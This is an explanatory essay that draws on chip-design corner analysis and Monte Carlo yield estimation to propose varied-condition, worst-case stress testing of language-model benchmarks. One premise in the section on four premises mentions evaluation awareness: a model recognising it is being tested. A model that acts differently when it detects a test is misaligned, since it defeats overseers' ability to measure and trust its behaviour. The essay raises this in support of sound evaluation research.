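# Corner Analysis and Monte Carlo Variation Sweeps from Chip Design as a Model for Stress-Testing AI Systems

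## Manufacturing variation in chips and standard conditions in AI tests

Chip designers use corner analysis and Monte Carlo analysis to find out whether a circuit will still work when its transistors, supply voltage or temperature depart from their intended values. In corner analysis, designers set several of these conditions to extremes at once and check the circuit. In Monte Carlo analysis, they draw the conditions at random many times and count how often the circuit fails. Both methods exist because a circuit can pass at nominal conditions, the single standard setting at which a designer first tests it, and still fail in many of the chips a factory makes.

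AI developers mostly test at a single standard setting too. They give a language model a fixed set of questions in a fixed wording and publish the average score. But users word their requests differently, and companies run the model with other settings and software. One proposal is to follow chip designers by varying the conditions on purpose and reporting the worst behaviour alongside the average.

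### Why identical transistors differ

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between the other two. The gate voltage at which current starts to flow is called the threshold voltage. Designers draw huge numbers of transistors with the same length and width, but the factory cannot make them identical. Engineers call the resulting differences process variation.

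Much of the variation comes from the small size of transistors. Manufacturers adjust a transistor's threshold voltage by adding foreign atoms, called dopants, to the silicon, and these atoms land at random. Gielen, Dehaene and colleagues (2007) point out in *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* that the typical error in the number of dopant atoms grows with the square root of that number. A transistor meant to have 10,000 dopant atoms is therefore typically off by about 100, or 1%, while one meant to have 100 is typically off by about 10, or 10%. The edges of a transistor are also slightly rough, and the same roughness is a larger fraction of a shorter transistor's length. Threshold voltages have also fallen, so the same shift is now proportionally larger. A shift of 50 millivolts is 7% of a 700-millivolt threshold and 25% of a 200-millivolt one.

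Shifts of that size are realistic. In *A Multi-Method Simulation Toolbox to Study Performance and Variability of Nanowire FETs* (2019), Seoane, Nagy and colleagues simulated a transistor with a 10-nanometre gate and found that its threshold voltage had a standard deviation of 55.5 millivolts from the combined effects of dopants, two kinds of edge roughness and the grain of the gate metal. Newer designs that stack one transistor on top of another also vary. In *Simultaneously Estimating Process Variation Effect, Work Function Fluctuation, and Random Dopant Fluctuation* (2025), Kola and Li simulated 300 random variants of such a stacked pair and found that static power, the power it draws without switching, fluctuated by about 82%. They also found that adding up the separate effects of each cause overstated the combined effect because the causes interact, which is a reason to vary them together.

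Some causes act on a whole chip. If a machine is slightly out of calibration, it can shift every transistor on the chip in the same direction, which is global variation. Random dopants and rough edges affect each transistor separately and make neighbours differ from each other, which is mismatch. Najm, Menezes and Ferzli (2007), in *A Yield Model for Integrated Circuits*, write the deviation of transistor i from its intended value as a sum:

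X(i) = X_dd + X_wd(i)

The first term, "die-to-die" (a die is one chip), has a single value for the whole chip, while the second, "within-die", can differ between transistors. The two are independent, so their variances add. Najm and colleagues split the within-die term into a position-dependent part that nearby transistors largely share and a purely random remainder.

Global variation and mismatch cause problems in different circuits. If a signal passes through 100 logic gates in a row and global variation makes every gate one picosecond slow, the signal arrives 100 picoseconds late. If each gate instead has an independent random error of about one picosecond, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is 10 picoseconds.

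Mismatch causes problems when a circuit relies on several parts being alike. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (Abovyan, Baschirotto and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-channel amplifier chip for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN. Each channel registers a particle when its signal crosses a threshold, and one 8-bit number sets that threshold for all eight. An operator can change the number to cancel a shift common to all the channels, but cannot correct one channel without shifting the other seven. The spread between channels is three to four times smaller than in the chip's predecessor, even though the new chip uses much smaller transistors. Abovyan and colleagues attribute this to better technology and process control, so shrinking a circuit does not always make its parts match worse.

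Voltage and temperature also vary. *GLOVA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) attributes voltage variation to imperfect external supplies and temperature variation to changing operating conditions. *PPAAS* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical ranges of within 10% of the nominal value for the supply voltage and −40 to 125 °C for temperature, around a standard 27 °C. These conditions mostly shift a whole chip, but the supply voltage also drops along the wires, so distant parts of a chip can receive slightly different voltages. A low supply voltage also increases the effect of existing process variation, because the gap between the supply and threshold voltages drives a transistor, and the same threshold error is a larger share of a smaller gap.

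(The vocabulary is not settled. *PPAAS* counts voltage and temperature among the "global variations", and *GLOVA* uses "mismatch" for differences between chips as well as within them. The narrower senses given above are easier to keep apart.)

### Specification and yield

This variation matters only when it pushes a circuit past its specification, the stated limit that separates a pass from a failure. One specification for the ATLAS chip is that the amplified signal must reach its peak within 15 nanoseconds, because a slow peak makes the particle's arrival time harder to measure precisely. Prototype chips had a peaking time of about 12 nanoseconds at standard conditions, which left a margin of 3. When the designers simulated fast and slow transistors, let the supply voltage vary by 10% and ran the temperature from 40 to 120 °C, the peaking time ranged from 11 to 15 nanoseconds, leaving no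 margin at the slow end.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that meet the specification. If 950 chips out of 1,000 peaked within 15 nanoseconds, the yield against that limit would be 95%. Designers need to know the yield before the factory makes any chips, and they usually estimate it with Monte Carlo sampling.

*Statistical Performance Modeling and Optimization* (Li, Le and Pileggi, 2006) divides yield loss into catastrophic loss, caused by physical defects such as a short circuit, and parametric loss, in which the chip is intact but its properties have drifted too far. Variation analysis deals with parametric loss. A chip that has drifted need not be scrapped, since manufacturers sort processors that miss their timing into lower-speed bins.

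Yield also depends on how strict the test limits are. A company tested 73,416 of the ATLAS chips for supply currents, threshold spread and two kinds of pulse timing, but not for peaking time. The same chips had a yield of 77.6% under tight limits and 93.2% under looser ones. For instance, the amplifier's input stage had to draw between 24 and 30 milliamps to pass the tight test and between 20 and 38 to pass the loose one.

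### What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions with known answers, and the published score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write that score as a chain of operations on the model m and the dataset D:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

P, the innermost operation, turns each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. It fixes the wording of the instructions, any worked examples and the layout. I is inference, in which the model produces its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator decides how to choose among these tokens, how many to allow and which character sequence ends the answer. E then extracts an answer from the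 model's text and marks it, and A averages the marks. Berriche and colleagues count nine separate settings across the four operations, and a published score comes from one combination of these settings.

AI tests usually word their prompts using a single template, or a handful. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, observe that most existing benchmarks offer little variation in prompts or in the way the model chooses tokens. They compare using one wording, taking the mean score over several, and taking the maximum over several. They don't include the minimum, which a chip designer would ask for. That is reasonable because they want to detect whether a half-trained model is improving, but it shows how far ordinary practice is from worst-case reporting.

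The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to the probabilities it has assigned. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, ran every model at 1.0. Several of the models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, accept no other value, so an outside evaluator could not have varied the temperature.

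The serving setup, the software that runs the model, is another test condition, and evaluators often leave it out of their reports. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) treats it as a separate experimental factor, alongside the model, the benchmark and the generation settings, because popular packages implement the sampling step differently.

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that one choice in how a test is run could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In the most striking case, a benchmark was set to stop generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a model that reasons before it answers, produced a line break during its reasoning and returned nothing. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points, but the problem was a fault in the test more than the model's sensitivity to its conditions.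 Typical effects were much smaller. Changing the rule that extracts the answer moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Even so, when the team standardised the settings and left the questions and correct answers alone, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

Qian and colleagues give a similar warning about rankings. They scored six Norwegian models under two defensible setups and got largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means identical order and −1 means exact reversal). The models were small, early in training and differed only in their training text, so they may have been hard to tell apart anyway. The two setups also differed in five settings at once, including the question format and the metric, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of any one setting.

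### Where the two pictures meet

The chain of operations helps in matching AI testing to chip testing, because only some of its steps affect what the model does. A change to the prompt or the inference settings produces new answers, whereas extraction, scoring and averaging only affect how existing answers are turned into a score.

| In chip design | In an AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| The circuit design | The model's trained weights (the numbers that training fixed) |
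| Input signals | The questions |
| Nominal conditions | The one prompt template, sampling setting and serving setup |
| Voltage and temperature in the field | The wordings, sampling settings and serving setups in real use |
| The measuring instrument | The extraction, scoring and averaging rules |
| Process variation | No direct counterpart: two copies of the same weights are identical |
| Specification | A required score or a limit on failures, where anyone has set one |

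A benchmark score is therefore most like a measurement of one circuit at nominal conditions, taken with many input signals. Averaging over thousands of questions makes the measurement more precise, but it still covers only one set of conditions.

A score of 93% means that the model answered 93% of the questions correctly at one setting, which is different from a yield of 93%. To measure something like a yield, an evaluator would first set a specification, such as at least 80% of questions correct, and then test the model under perhaps 100 combinations of wording, sampling and serving drawn to reflect real use. If the model met the specification in 93 of them, the counterpart of yield would be 93%. The lowest of the 100 scores would be the worst result found, but not necessarily the true worst case.

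### Corners, corner cases and logic errors

A corner is a test point at which several conditions are at extremes together, such as slow transistors, low voltage and high temperature. Designers care about these combinations because the critical conditions usually lie there, as Weber and Duarte (2017) note in *Circuit Design*. In software and functional testing, a corner case is a rare combination of circumstances that the designer may never have thought of. Engineers do mix the two terms. Najm and colleagues, for example, call the files that describe process corners "corner-case files". But designers can list the corners before testing starts, since they know the range of each condition, whereas they often learn of a corner case only when something goes wrong.

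The predecessor of the ATLAS chip had a corner case of this sort. Each channel contained two comparators, circuits that respond when a signal exceeds a set level. The second comparator was supposed to start a short period in which the channel ignored further signals, but a small enough pulse could trigger only the first, and then the period did not begin. Operators worked around the flaw from 2009 to 2025 by raising another setting, and the new design removed it.

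That flaw was in the design, so a perfect factory would have reproduced it in every copy. Engineers look for such errors through functional verification, which checks whether a design does the right thing for each input. It has its own methods, such as coverage-driven verification, in which engineers track which listed situations their tests have reached. In variation analysis, engineers assume the logic is correct and check whether real chips will carry it out within the specification. The same distinction applies to AI testing. If a model gets a question wrong under every wording and setting, it lacks the ability, and a sweep of conditions will add nothing to the first result. A sweep could, however, find a variation problem, where a model answers correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly under a harmless rewording.

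### Four premises

The case for borrowing the chip methods rests on four premises.

1. **Evaluators can list the conditions that vary in use.** A chip designer's list is short: process, voltage, temperature and perhaps the electrical load. For a language model it would include wording, format, sampling settings and serving software. For an agent, a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, it would also include the state of those tools and of their surroundings.

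2. **Evaluators can measure the ranges or likelihoods of those conditions.** Chip factories measure their own transistors and supply the figures to designers. Corner analysis needs only the ranges, while Monte Carlo sampling needs to know how likely each value is.

3. **Behaviour at tested points tells evaluators about untested ones.** A designer who sees a circuit pass at 27 °C and at 125 °C will usually infer that it passes at 80 °C. The AI version would be an inference from the wordings and settings in the test to the ones that users and companies will choose.

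4. **The system behaves under test as it does in use.** A transistor cannot detect that someone is measuring it. A language model may recognise that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and the premise requires that this recognition leave its behaviour unchanged.

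## Corners: testing a design at the extremes

A digital chip contains two kinds of transistor. N-type transistors pull a logic gate's output down to zero volts, and p-type transistors pull it up to the supply voltage. The factory forms the two kinds in partly separate steps, so one kind can come out slow while the other comes out fast. Engineers therefore describe the state of the process with two letters, giving the n-type transistors first:

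- TT: both kinds typical
- SS: both slow
- FF: both fast
- SF: slow n-type, fast p-type
- FS: fast n-type, slow p-type

Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others, supply a simulation model for each of the five. Engineers call all five process corners, although TT sits in the middle. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Corner Explosion*, João Geada of the software company Ansys describes the corners as the edges of a box around whatever comes out of the foundry. Companies choose the size of the box. Tetelbaum (2014), in *Corner-based Timing Signoff and What Is Next*, reports that at sign-off, the final set of checks before manufacture, they usually put the edges three standard deviations from the typical value.

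SF and FS matter because some properties depend on the balance between the two kinds of transistor. An inverter, the simplest logic gate, gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one. The input voltage at which it flips shifts if only one kind of transistor is slow, but hardly moves if both are. Weber and Duarte warn that designers easily overlook these mixed corners.

### Crossing process with voltage and temperature

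Designers then simulate each process setting at several voltages and temperatures. VLSI-DA's *Multi-corner timing analysis* (2024) uses a set of open-source files as a teaching example. In those files, the worst case is slow transistors at 100 °C and 1.60 volts, and the typical case is typical transistors at 25 °C and 1.80 volts.

Research on analog circuits often uses a fuller grid. *PVTSizing 2.0* (2026) tests three of its four circuits at five process settings, three voltages and three temperatures, which makes 45 combinations. If a chip also has four power modes, such as full speed, low power, standby and sleep, the count becomes

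5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 180 runs.

Process, voltage and temperature are all at an extreme in only 64 of these (4 × 2 × 2 × 4). The other 116 have at least one of them at its middle value. Tetelbaum wants the middle values in the set because most manufactured chips will lie near them. They also help when the worst result lies between the extremes, which does happen.

*AnalogScout* (2026) writes the requirement for a pass as

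f_i(x, c) meets s_i, for every i and every c in C.

Here x stands for the transistor sizes the designer has chosen, c is one corner from the set C, f_i is a measured property such as gain, and s_i is the specification for that property. One miss at one corner fails the whole design. Designers cannot shorten the work by finding the single worst corner, because each property has its own. Weber and Duarte give these for an inverter:

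| Property | Worst transistors | Worst supply voltage | Worst temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | SS | Low | Usually high, but low at very low voltages |
| Leakage (current drawn while idle) | FF | High | High |
| Current drawn while switching | FF | High | Low |
| Input voltage at which it flips | SF or FS | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

Even timing has two opposite limits. A signal must reach a storage element before the clock triggers that element to store it (the setup check), and it must not change again too soon afterwards (the hold check). VLSI-DA explains that designers look for late signals at slow corners and early ones at fast corners.

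### When corners bound everything between them

Suppose a signal takes 1,000 picoseconds to cross a chip at nominal conditions. Slow transistors add 15%, low voltage adds 10% and heat adds 5%. With all three at once the signal takes

1,000 × 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.05 ≈ 1,328 picoseconds.

If the limit is 1,200 picoseconds, the circuit passes when only one condition is at its extreme but fails when all three are, so testing the conditions separately would have missed the failure.

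The 1,328-picosecond figure also covers combinations that nobody simulated. Suppose a chip has moderately slow transistors and runs a little warm on a slightly low supply. Making its transistors as slow as the range allows, then lowering the voltage and raising the temperature to their limits, cannot shorten the delay at any step, so the original delay was at most 1,328 picoseconds. The same argument works from any starting point inside the box, provided the measured quantity moves in only one direction as each condition changes and the others stay fixed. Weber and Duarte state the rule for straight-line responses, where the worst case is always at an extreme, but it also holds for curved responses that never reverse direction.

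Heat might lengthen the delay at one voltage and shorten it at another. As long as it acts in only one direction at each voltage, the worst result still lies at a corner, but the designer does not know which one and has to test them all. If the delay rises and then falls as the temperature goes up, even testing every corner can miss the worst result.

The third premise for AI testing, that evaluators can learn about untested points from behaviour at tested ones, needs some regularity of this kind. Voltage has a low and a high extreme, but it is far from obvious that the possible wordings of a prompt have extremes.

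### Temperature inversion

Heat slows a transistor by making the charge carriers in the silicon less mobile, and speeds it up by lowering the threshold voltage. The loss of mobility matters more at a high supply voltage, but at a low one the drop in threshold can matter more, and then the circuit runs faster when hot. Engineers call this temperature inversion.

A simplified calculation shows how the effect reverses. Assume that a transistor's current is proportional to carrier mobility times the difference between the supply and threshold voltages. Assume also that the threshold is 0.40 volts at 0 °C and falls by 2 millivolts per degree, roughly the rate Weber and Duarte give, so that it reaches 0.24 volts at 80 °C. Mobility falls by 30% over the same range.

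- On a 1.1-volt supply, the gap grows from 0.70 to 0.86 volts, or by 23%. The current changes by a factor of 1.23 × 0.70 = 0.86, so the hot transistor is slower.
- On a 0.7-volt supply, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.46 volts, or by 53%. The factor is 1.53 × 0.70 = 1.07, so the hot transistor is faster.

In *Ti-states*, Zu, Huang and colleagues (2017) measured temperature inversion on an AMD laptop processor. They held the chip at set temperatures and counted how many inverters a signal could pass through in one clock cycle. At 0.7 volts the circuit was more than 15% faster at 80 °C than at 0 °C, but at 1.1 volts it was slightly slower. The crossover lay between 0.9 and 1 volt. Half of the graphics unit's operating states fell below it, so the effect occurred in ordinary use. Designers could once ignore temperature inversion because the crossover lay well below normal supply voltages, but the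 crossover has risen towards them as transistors have shrunk.

A designer who always treats heat as the worst case will pick the wrong corner for a low-voltage chip. Kahng (2015) concludes in *New Game, New Goal Posts* that designers must check both the hot and cold corners when the supply voltage is near the crossover.

Temperature inversion can also make a one-factor-at-a-time search miss the worst case. In this popular shortcut, the designer varies each condition alone around its nominal value, notes the worst setting of each, and combines them. With three values per condition, n conditions need 2n + 1 runs instead of the 3^n in the full grid, so ten conditions need 21 runs instead of 59,049. Weber and Duarte apply the shortcut to an inverter that must work at a very low minimum voltage. They sweep temperature at the nominal voltage, where heat is worse, so the search gives slow transistors,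 low voltage and high temperature as the worst case. The true worst case is slow transistors, low voltage and low temperature. In their experience, the shortcut finds perhaps half of the true worst combinations. They fix this by setting the voltage to its minimum first, then choosing the process setting, and sweeping temperature last.

In that example the true worst case was still at a corner. Tetelbaum describes a harder situation, in which the extreme delay falls at some temperature between the two ends. It can arise because a signal passes through wires as well as gates, and wires always get slower with heat. These delays for a low-voltage chip are invented, but they show the mechanism:

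| Temperature | Delay in gates | Delay in wires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 °C | 70 ps | 30 ps | 100 ps |
| 27 °C | 55 ps | 40 ps | 95 ps |
| 125 °C | 45 ps | 55 ps | 100 ps |

Each part only rises or only falls, but the total falls and then rises. If the signal must take at least 98 picoseconds to arrive, the circuit passes at both extremes but fails at room temperature. Testing at a third temperature would catch this case, but Tetelbaum warns that even three may be too few, since the turning point can lie anywhere in the range.

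Designers sometimes create such curves on purpose. A bandgap reference is a circuit that supplies a steady voltage by adding one voltage that rises with temperature to another that falls. The two slopes cancel near the middle of the temperature range and leave a shallow arch, so the output is usually highest at a moderate temperature. Weber and Duarte observe that temperature is often a difficult condition because designers have worked to make their circuits insensitive to it. For this reason, *PVTSizing 2.0* treats its bandgap reference separately, sweeping the temperature from −40 to 125 °C at each of 15 combinations of process and voltage.

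### Why corners suit digital logic better than analog circuits

Weber and Duarte trust foundry corners on their own only for pure digital logic in which mismatch has almost no effect. Foundries choose the SS and FF settings to represent the slowest and fastest digital gates, and speed is most of what a digital designer needs to know. Mismatch also partly cancels along a chain of many gates, as in the picosecond example in the previous section.

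In an analog circuit, mismatch between transistors that should be identical can be the main source of error. A comparator, for example, feeds the two voltages it compares to a pair of such transistors. At the SS corner, both thresholds might rise by 50 millivolts, but the difference between them stays at zero. The difference is also zero at FF, SF and FS, so corner simulation shows no error from mismatch. If the thresholds of real pairs typically differ by 5 millivolts, real comparators will typically be wrong by about that much. *GLOVA*, by Kim and colleagues, describes corner simulation as mainly a test of global variation between chips.

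Correlations cause a different error. An analog circuit may depend on resistors and capacitors as well as transistors, and designers can obtain slow and fast settings for each. Weber and Duarte warn that a designer who combines slow resistors, fast transistors and slow capacitors, all at 5 sigma, will usually over-design the circuit, so that it tolerates far more than it needs to.

Suppose the three parts vary independently, and each shifts an output by 1 millivolt per sigma. Setting all three to 5 sigma in the harmful direction makes the designer prepare for a shift of 15 millivolts. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total shift is √3, or about 1.7 millivolts, and a 5-sigma shift of the total is only 8.7 millivolts. The chance that all three parts pass 5 sigma in the harmful direction on the same chip is about 2 in 100 billion billion. But if the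 three parts always moved together, 15 millivolts would be the right figure. A designer needs to know the correlations to choose between these figures, and a set of corners does not include them.

One set of corners can therefore be too lenient, because it leaves out mismatch, and too harsh, because it exaggerates the joint extremes. The foundry's choice of sigma may also be wrong for the product. Weber and Duarte describe corners set at 6 sigma for a high-performance circuit whose designer would accept the yield at 2 sigma.

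All About Circuits' *Simulating Device and Process Variation in SPICE*, a chapter of a textbook on analog chips, goes further, saying that the four extreme process corners can just about predict the speed of digital chips but that the method "doesn't work for analog circuits", where random sampling is the only answer. That is convincing for process corners, since the foundry's bundles of transistor properties may not match the ones a given amplifier is sensitive to. It is less convincing for voltage and temperature, because the product's data sheet gives their limits and an amplifier, like a processor, must work at them. Kim and colleagues recommend using both methods, testing random mismatch under a range of voltages and temperatures.

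Digital designers have had to make a similar adjustment. Kahng describes two versions of the slow corner. The older version, SS, includes both mismatch and global variation, which the whole chip shares, so it assumes that every gate is slow for both reasons. The newer "global" version, SSG, includes only global variation. Timing software then adds an allowance for mismatch that depends on the signal's path. This avoids overestimating the delay through a long chain of gates, where mismatch mostly averages out.

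### How the sets grew

Early digital designers used two corners, one with the longest gate delays and one with the shortest. Tetelbaum reports that by 2013 companies were using between 12 and 126, and shows how quickly a full grid grows:

| Conditions crossed | Combinations |
|---|---|
| SS and FF, 2 voltages, 2 temperatures, 4 extremes of wire resistance and capacitance | 32 |
| The same with typical values added (3 × 3 × 3 × 5) | 135 |
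| The mixed corners SF and FS added (5 × 3 × 3 × 5) | 225 |
| Each of those for a new chip and for an aged one | 450 |

Separate settings for vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring, would take the total past 1,000. Tetelbaum's company was developing statistical alternatives to corners, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem, but other engineers give figures of the same order. Hitendra Divecha of Cadence, a chip-design software company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Taming Corner Explosion In Complex Chips* that mobile and high-performance products have 300 to 400 corners at sign-off. Makers of simple connected devices may need only the minimum set and some extra margin. Another Cadence manager, Steven Lewis, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers check between 800 and 1,100 combinations.

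Part of the growth comes from voltage. Kahng notes that logic in one generation of chips could run on anything from 0.46 to 1.25 volts, and that a complex chip could have more than 20 regions with separate supplies. When a signal crosses between regions, the sending side may be at its highest voltage and the receiving side at its lowest, so designers need corners for these combinations too. Wiring adds more corners because the factory prints neighbouring wires on the densest layers in separate steps, and a small misalignment between the steps changes the spacing.

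Corners create work not only for chip designers but also for foundries and library suppliers, who have to measure every standard circuit in simulation at every corner before anyone can use it. According to Cadence's *Liberate Trio* (2026), a typical library has grown from fewer than 100 standard circuits and a handful of corners to more than 1,200 circuits and more than 200 corners, which makes more than 240,000 combinations. *Library Characterization gets a Boost from AI* (Payne, 2026) reports that this work can take weeks for the newest processes.

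### Dropping corners

Designers reduce the set of corners mainly by looking for domination. One corner dominates another if its result is always at least as bad, so a design that passes at the first doesn't need to be tested at the second. For gate delay at a comfortable supply voltage, slow transistors at low voltage dominate slow transistors at nominal voltage. The one-direction condition applies here too, and it must hold for the property the designer is checking.

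Tetelbaum gives a case in which designers cannot safely drop the combination of slow transistors and fast wires, even though slow transistors with slow wires looks worse. The setup check compares the delay of the data with the delay of the clock signal that tells the receiving element to store it. Suppose the data spends 900 picoseconds in gates, the clock ticks every 900 picoseconds, and the clock signal takes another 100 picoseconds to reach the receiving element through a wire. The time to spare is 900 + 100 − 900 = 100 picoseconds.

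Now suppose slow transistors add 10% to the gate delay, so the data takes 990 picoseconds. If the wires are 20% slow, the clock signal takes 120 picoseconds to arrive, and the margin is 900 + 120 − 990 = 30 picoseconds. If the wires are 20% fast, the clock signal takes 80 picoseconds and the margin is 900 + 80 − 990 = −10 picoseconds, so the circuit fails only at the corner that looked redundant. Tetelbaum estimates that any one path usually has its worst result at only three or four corners, but those corners differ from path to path, and a chip has many paths.

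Companies therefore rely heavily on judgement. Kahng writes that the central engineering team that chooses the corners has enormous influence on product quality, effort and schedule. Magdy Abadir of the software company Helic told Semiconductor Engineering that designers often work at a corner somewhat milder than the worst and run the harshest ones in the last month or two. Abadir called this "a very non-scientific endeavor".

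Software can make the choice more systematic. *AnalogScout* notes that some automatic design methods simulate only the currently worst corners, while others group corners that give similar results. Weber and Duarte describe adaptive searches that begin with one-factor-at-a-time runs and fit a curve through the results. The fitted model also estimates its error, which is zero at the simulated points and grows between them. The software can then place the next run where the estimated error is large or the predicted result looks bad. Weber and Duarte expect such searches to need between a twentieth and a half of the runs in the full grid.

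All these methods depend on results from earlier runs, but the worst corner can move when the designer changes the circuit. If the designer widens a few transistors, a corner that was safe to ignore may become the critical one. Weber and Duarte reserve the full grid for when simulations are quick, when the designer distrusts some part of the circuit, and for a last run before sign-off.

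## Monte Carlo sampling: estimating how many chips will work

A design that passes at every corner still has an unknown yield, because a set of corners does not include how often each combination of conditions occurs. To estimate the yield, designers make a large batch of imaginary chips in a simulator and count how many work:

1. They draw a value for each varying property of each transistor, such as its threshold voltage, from the foundry's statistical model. One complete set of values is one imaginary chip.
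2. They simulate the circuit with those values.
3. They compare the results with the specification. The chip passes only if it meets every limit.
4. They repeat this with fresh draws and divide the number of passes by the number of chips.

Weber and Duarte like the saying that a designer can learn more from a single draw than from a hundred nominal simulations. In a nominal simulation every pair of transistors matches perfectly, which no real pair does, so the result is partly an artificial best case. A single prototype is much closer to a random draw.

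### How accuracy depends on the number of draws

Write x for the full set of drawn values and f(x) for their probability density. Let I(x) be 1 if the chip fails and 0 if it passes. The true failure rate is the total probability of all the failing combinations:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

Designers cannot solve this integral directly for a real circuit because they can find I(x) only by simulating the circuit at each x. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the integral as the share of failures among N random draws of x.

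Each draw adds either a 0 or a 1 to the count and has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides that variance by N, so the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With 30 failures in 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.54 percentage points, and the true failure rate probably lies between 1.9% and 4.1%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

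The formula does not include the number of variables, because each draw ends in one pass or one failure whether a circuit has 6 varying properties or 6,000. With a single variable, a grid of evenly spaced points does better than random sampling, since the error of a simple sum falls in proportion to 1/N. But with six variables, halving the grid spacing in every direction takes 2^6 = 64 times as many points.

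Monte Carlo sampling also doesn't need the one-direction assumption that corners depend on. The share of failures in a random sample approaches the true rate as the sample grows, however irregularly a circuit responds to its conditions. This suits AI testing, where there are many conditions and nobody knows whether scores respond to them smoothly. But an evaluator has to draw each condition in proportion to how often it occurs in use, and the result estimates the failure rate without limiting how bad a failure can be.

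When failures are rare, designers care about the error as a fraction of the failure rate p, which is about 1/√(Np) for N simulations. Since Np is the expected number of failures in the sample, the accuracy depends on how many failures the designer sees. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100/p simulations. At a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million simulations.

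*Breaking the Simulation Barrier* (Dolecek, Qazi and colleagues, 2008) describes 100/p draws as giving 90% accuracy with 90% confidence. This overstates the confidence. With 100/p draws, the standard error is about 10% of p, and an estimate falls within one standard error of the truth only about 68% of the time. Reaching 90% confidence would take about 270/p draws.

### Where the distributions come from

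Foundries get their distributions by measuring transistors. According to *Variation in Transistor Performance and Leakage in Nanometer Scale Technologies*, accurate figures require many measurements on many kinds of transistor, in different layouts and environments. Engineers then fit a statistical model to the measurements, usually with a bell curve for each property.

For mismatch, a common starting point is Pelgrom's law, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenYield*, give as

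σ = A/√(W × L).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the threshold voltage, W and L are the transistor's width and length, and A is a constant of 2 to 4 millivolt-micrometres in modern processes. With A = 3, a transistor 0.1 micrometres wide and 0.05 micrometres long has a standard deviation of about 42 millivolts. Quadrupling its area halves that to 21 millivolts, so designers make transistors larger when they need their threshold voltages to match.

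Foundries check such a model by drawing from it and comparing the draws with real transistors. *4.2 Global Statistical Modeling Results*, in the documentation for GlobalFoundries' open GF180MCU design kit, compares the spread of n-type and p-type transistors and the covariance between the two. If the covariance were wrong, the model would produce chips with slow n-type and fast p-type transistors too often or too rarely. The check used 500 draws, and the documentation suggests 100 to 200 for normal work.

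GF180MCU PDK's *4.1 Statistical Models Syntax & Usage* also describes a setting that widens or narrows the global variation without changing mismatch. The default is 3, and designers can lower it if the factory's real spread is smaller than its stated limits. The default distribution therefore partly reflects what the foundry will accept, and may be wider than what it currently produces.

Drawing more samples does not correct errors in the circuit model. Shen and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on memory yield and found that over 85% used heavily simplified circuits. In their own tests, leaving out the wiring's resistance and capacitance made the time to read a memory cell look 18.7 times shorter than it was. They had a reason to stress the problem because they were introducing a more realistic set of test circuits, but an error of that size would be much larger than any sampling error.

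The second premise for AI testing requires a counterpart to the foundry's model, with figures for how often users choose each kind of wording and companies choose each setting.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose all 1,000 simulated chips pass. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it, which wrongly implies that the designer has proved the circuit never fails.

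A better method is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% for 1,000 draws gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 random draws produce no failures, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows 3,000 failures per million chips, and a circuit with that failure rate would pass this test about one time in 20. In general, the bound after n draws without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 draws, a typical number in everyday design work, the bound is 1.5%.

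Weber and Duarte turn the rule around to find how many clean draws a designer needs for a given target. These figures count failures on one side of the bell curve only:

| Target | Failure rate | Draws needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 2.3% | 130 |
| 3 sigma | 0.14% | 2,200 |
| 4 sigma | 32 in a million | 95,000 |
| 5 sigma | 0.29 in a million | 10 million |
| 6 sigma | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

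These are minimums. If a circuit is good to 6 sigma, about 2,000 draws will show that it meets a 3-sigma target, because almost certainly none will fail. If it is good to only 3.15 sigma, some draws will fail, and the designer needs about 16,000 to show that failures are rare enough. If it only just meets the target, no number of draws will be enough to show that it does.

The bottom rows matter for parts that a chip repeats many times, such as memory cells. Shen and colleagues calculate that a memory with about a million cells needs a failure rate per cell below about one in 10 million to reach a 90% yield. Measuring a rate that low by ordinary sampling takes about a billion simulations.

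### Corners and Monte Carlo compared

Weber and Duarte set the two methods side by side. These are their verdicts, slightly reworded:

| Task | Corners | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for pure digital logic | Low | Medium |
| Effort with many types of component | High | Medium |
| Checking the timing of hand-designed digital logic | Yes | Inefficient |
| Checking an analog circuit's operating conditions | Yes | Yes, but harder to analyse |
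| Keeping components correctly correlated | No | Yes |
| Finding the spread of analog performance | Inaccurate | Yes |
| Estimating yield | No | Yes |
| Finding the worst performance | Inaccurate | Only for a chosen yield |
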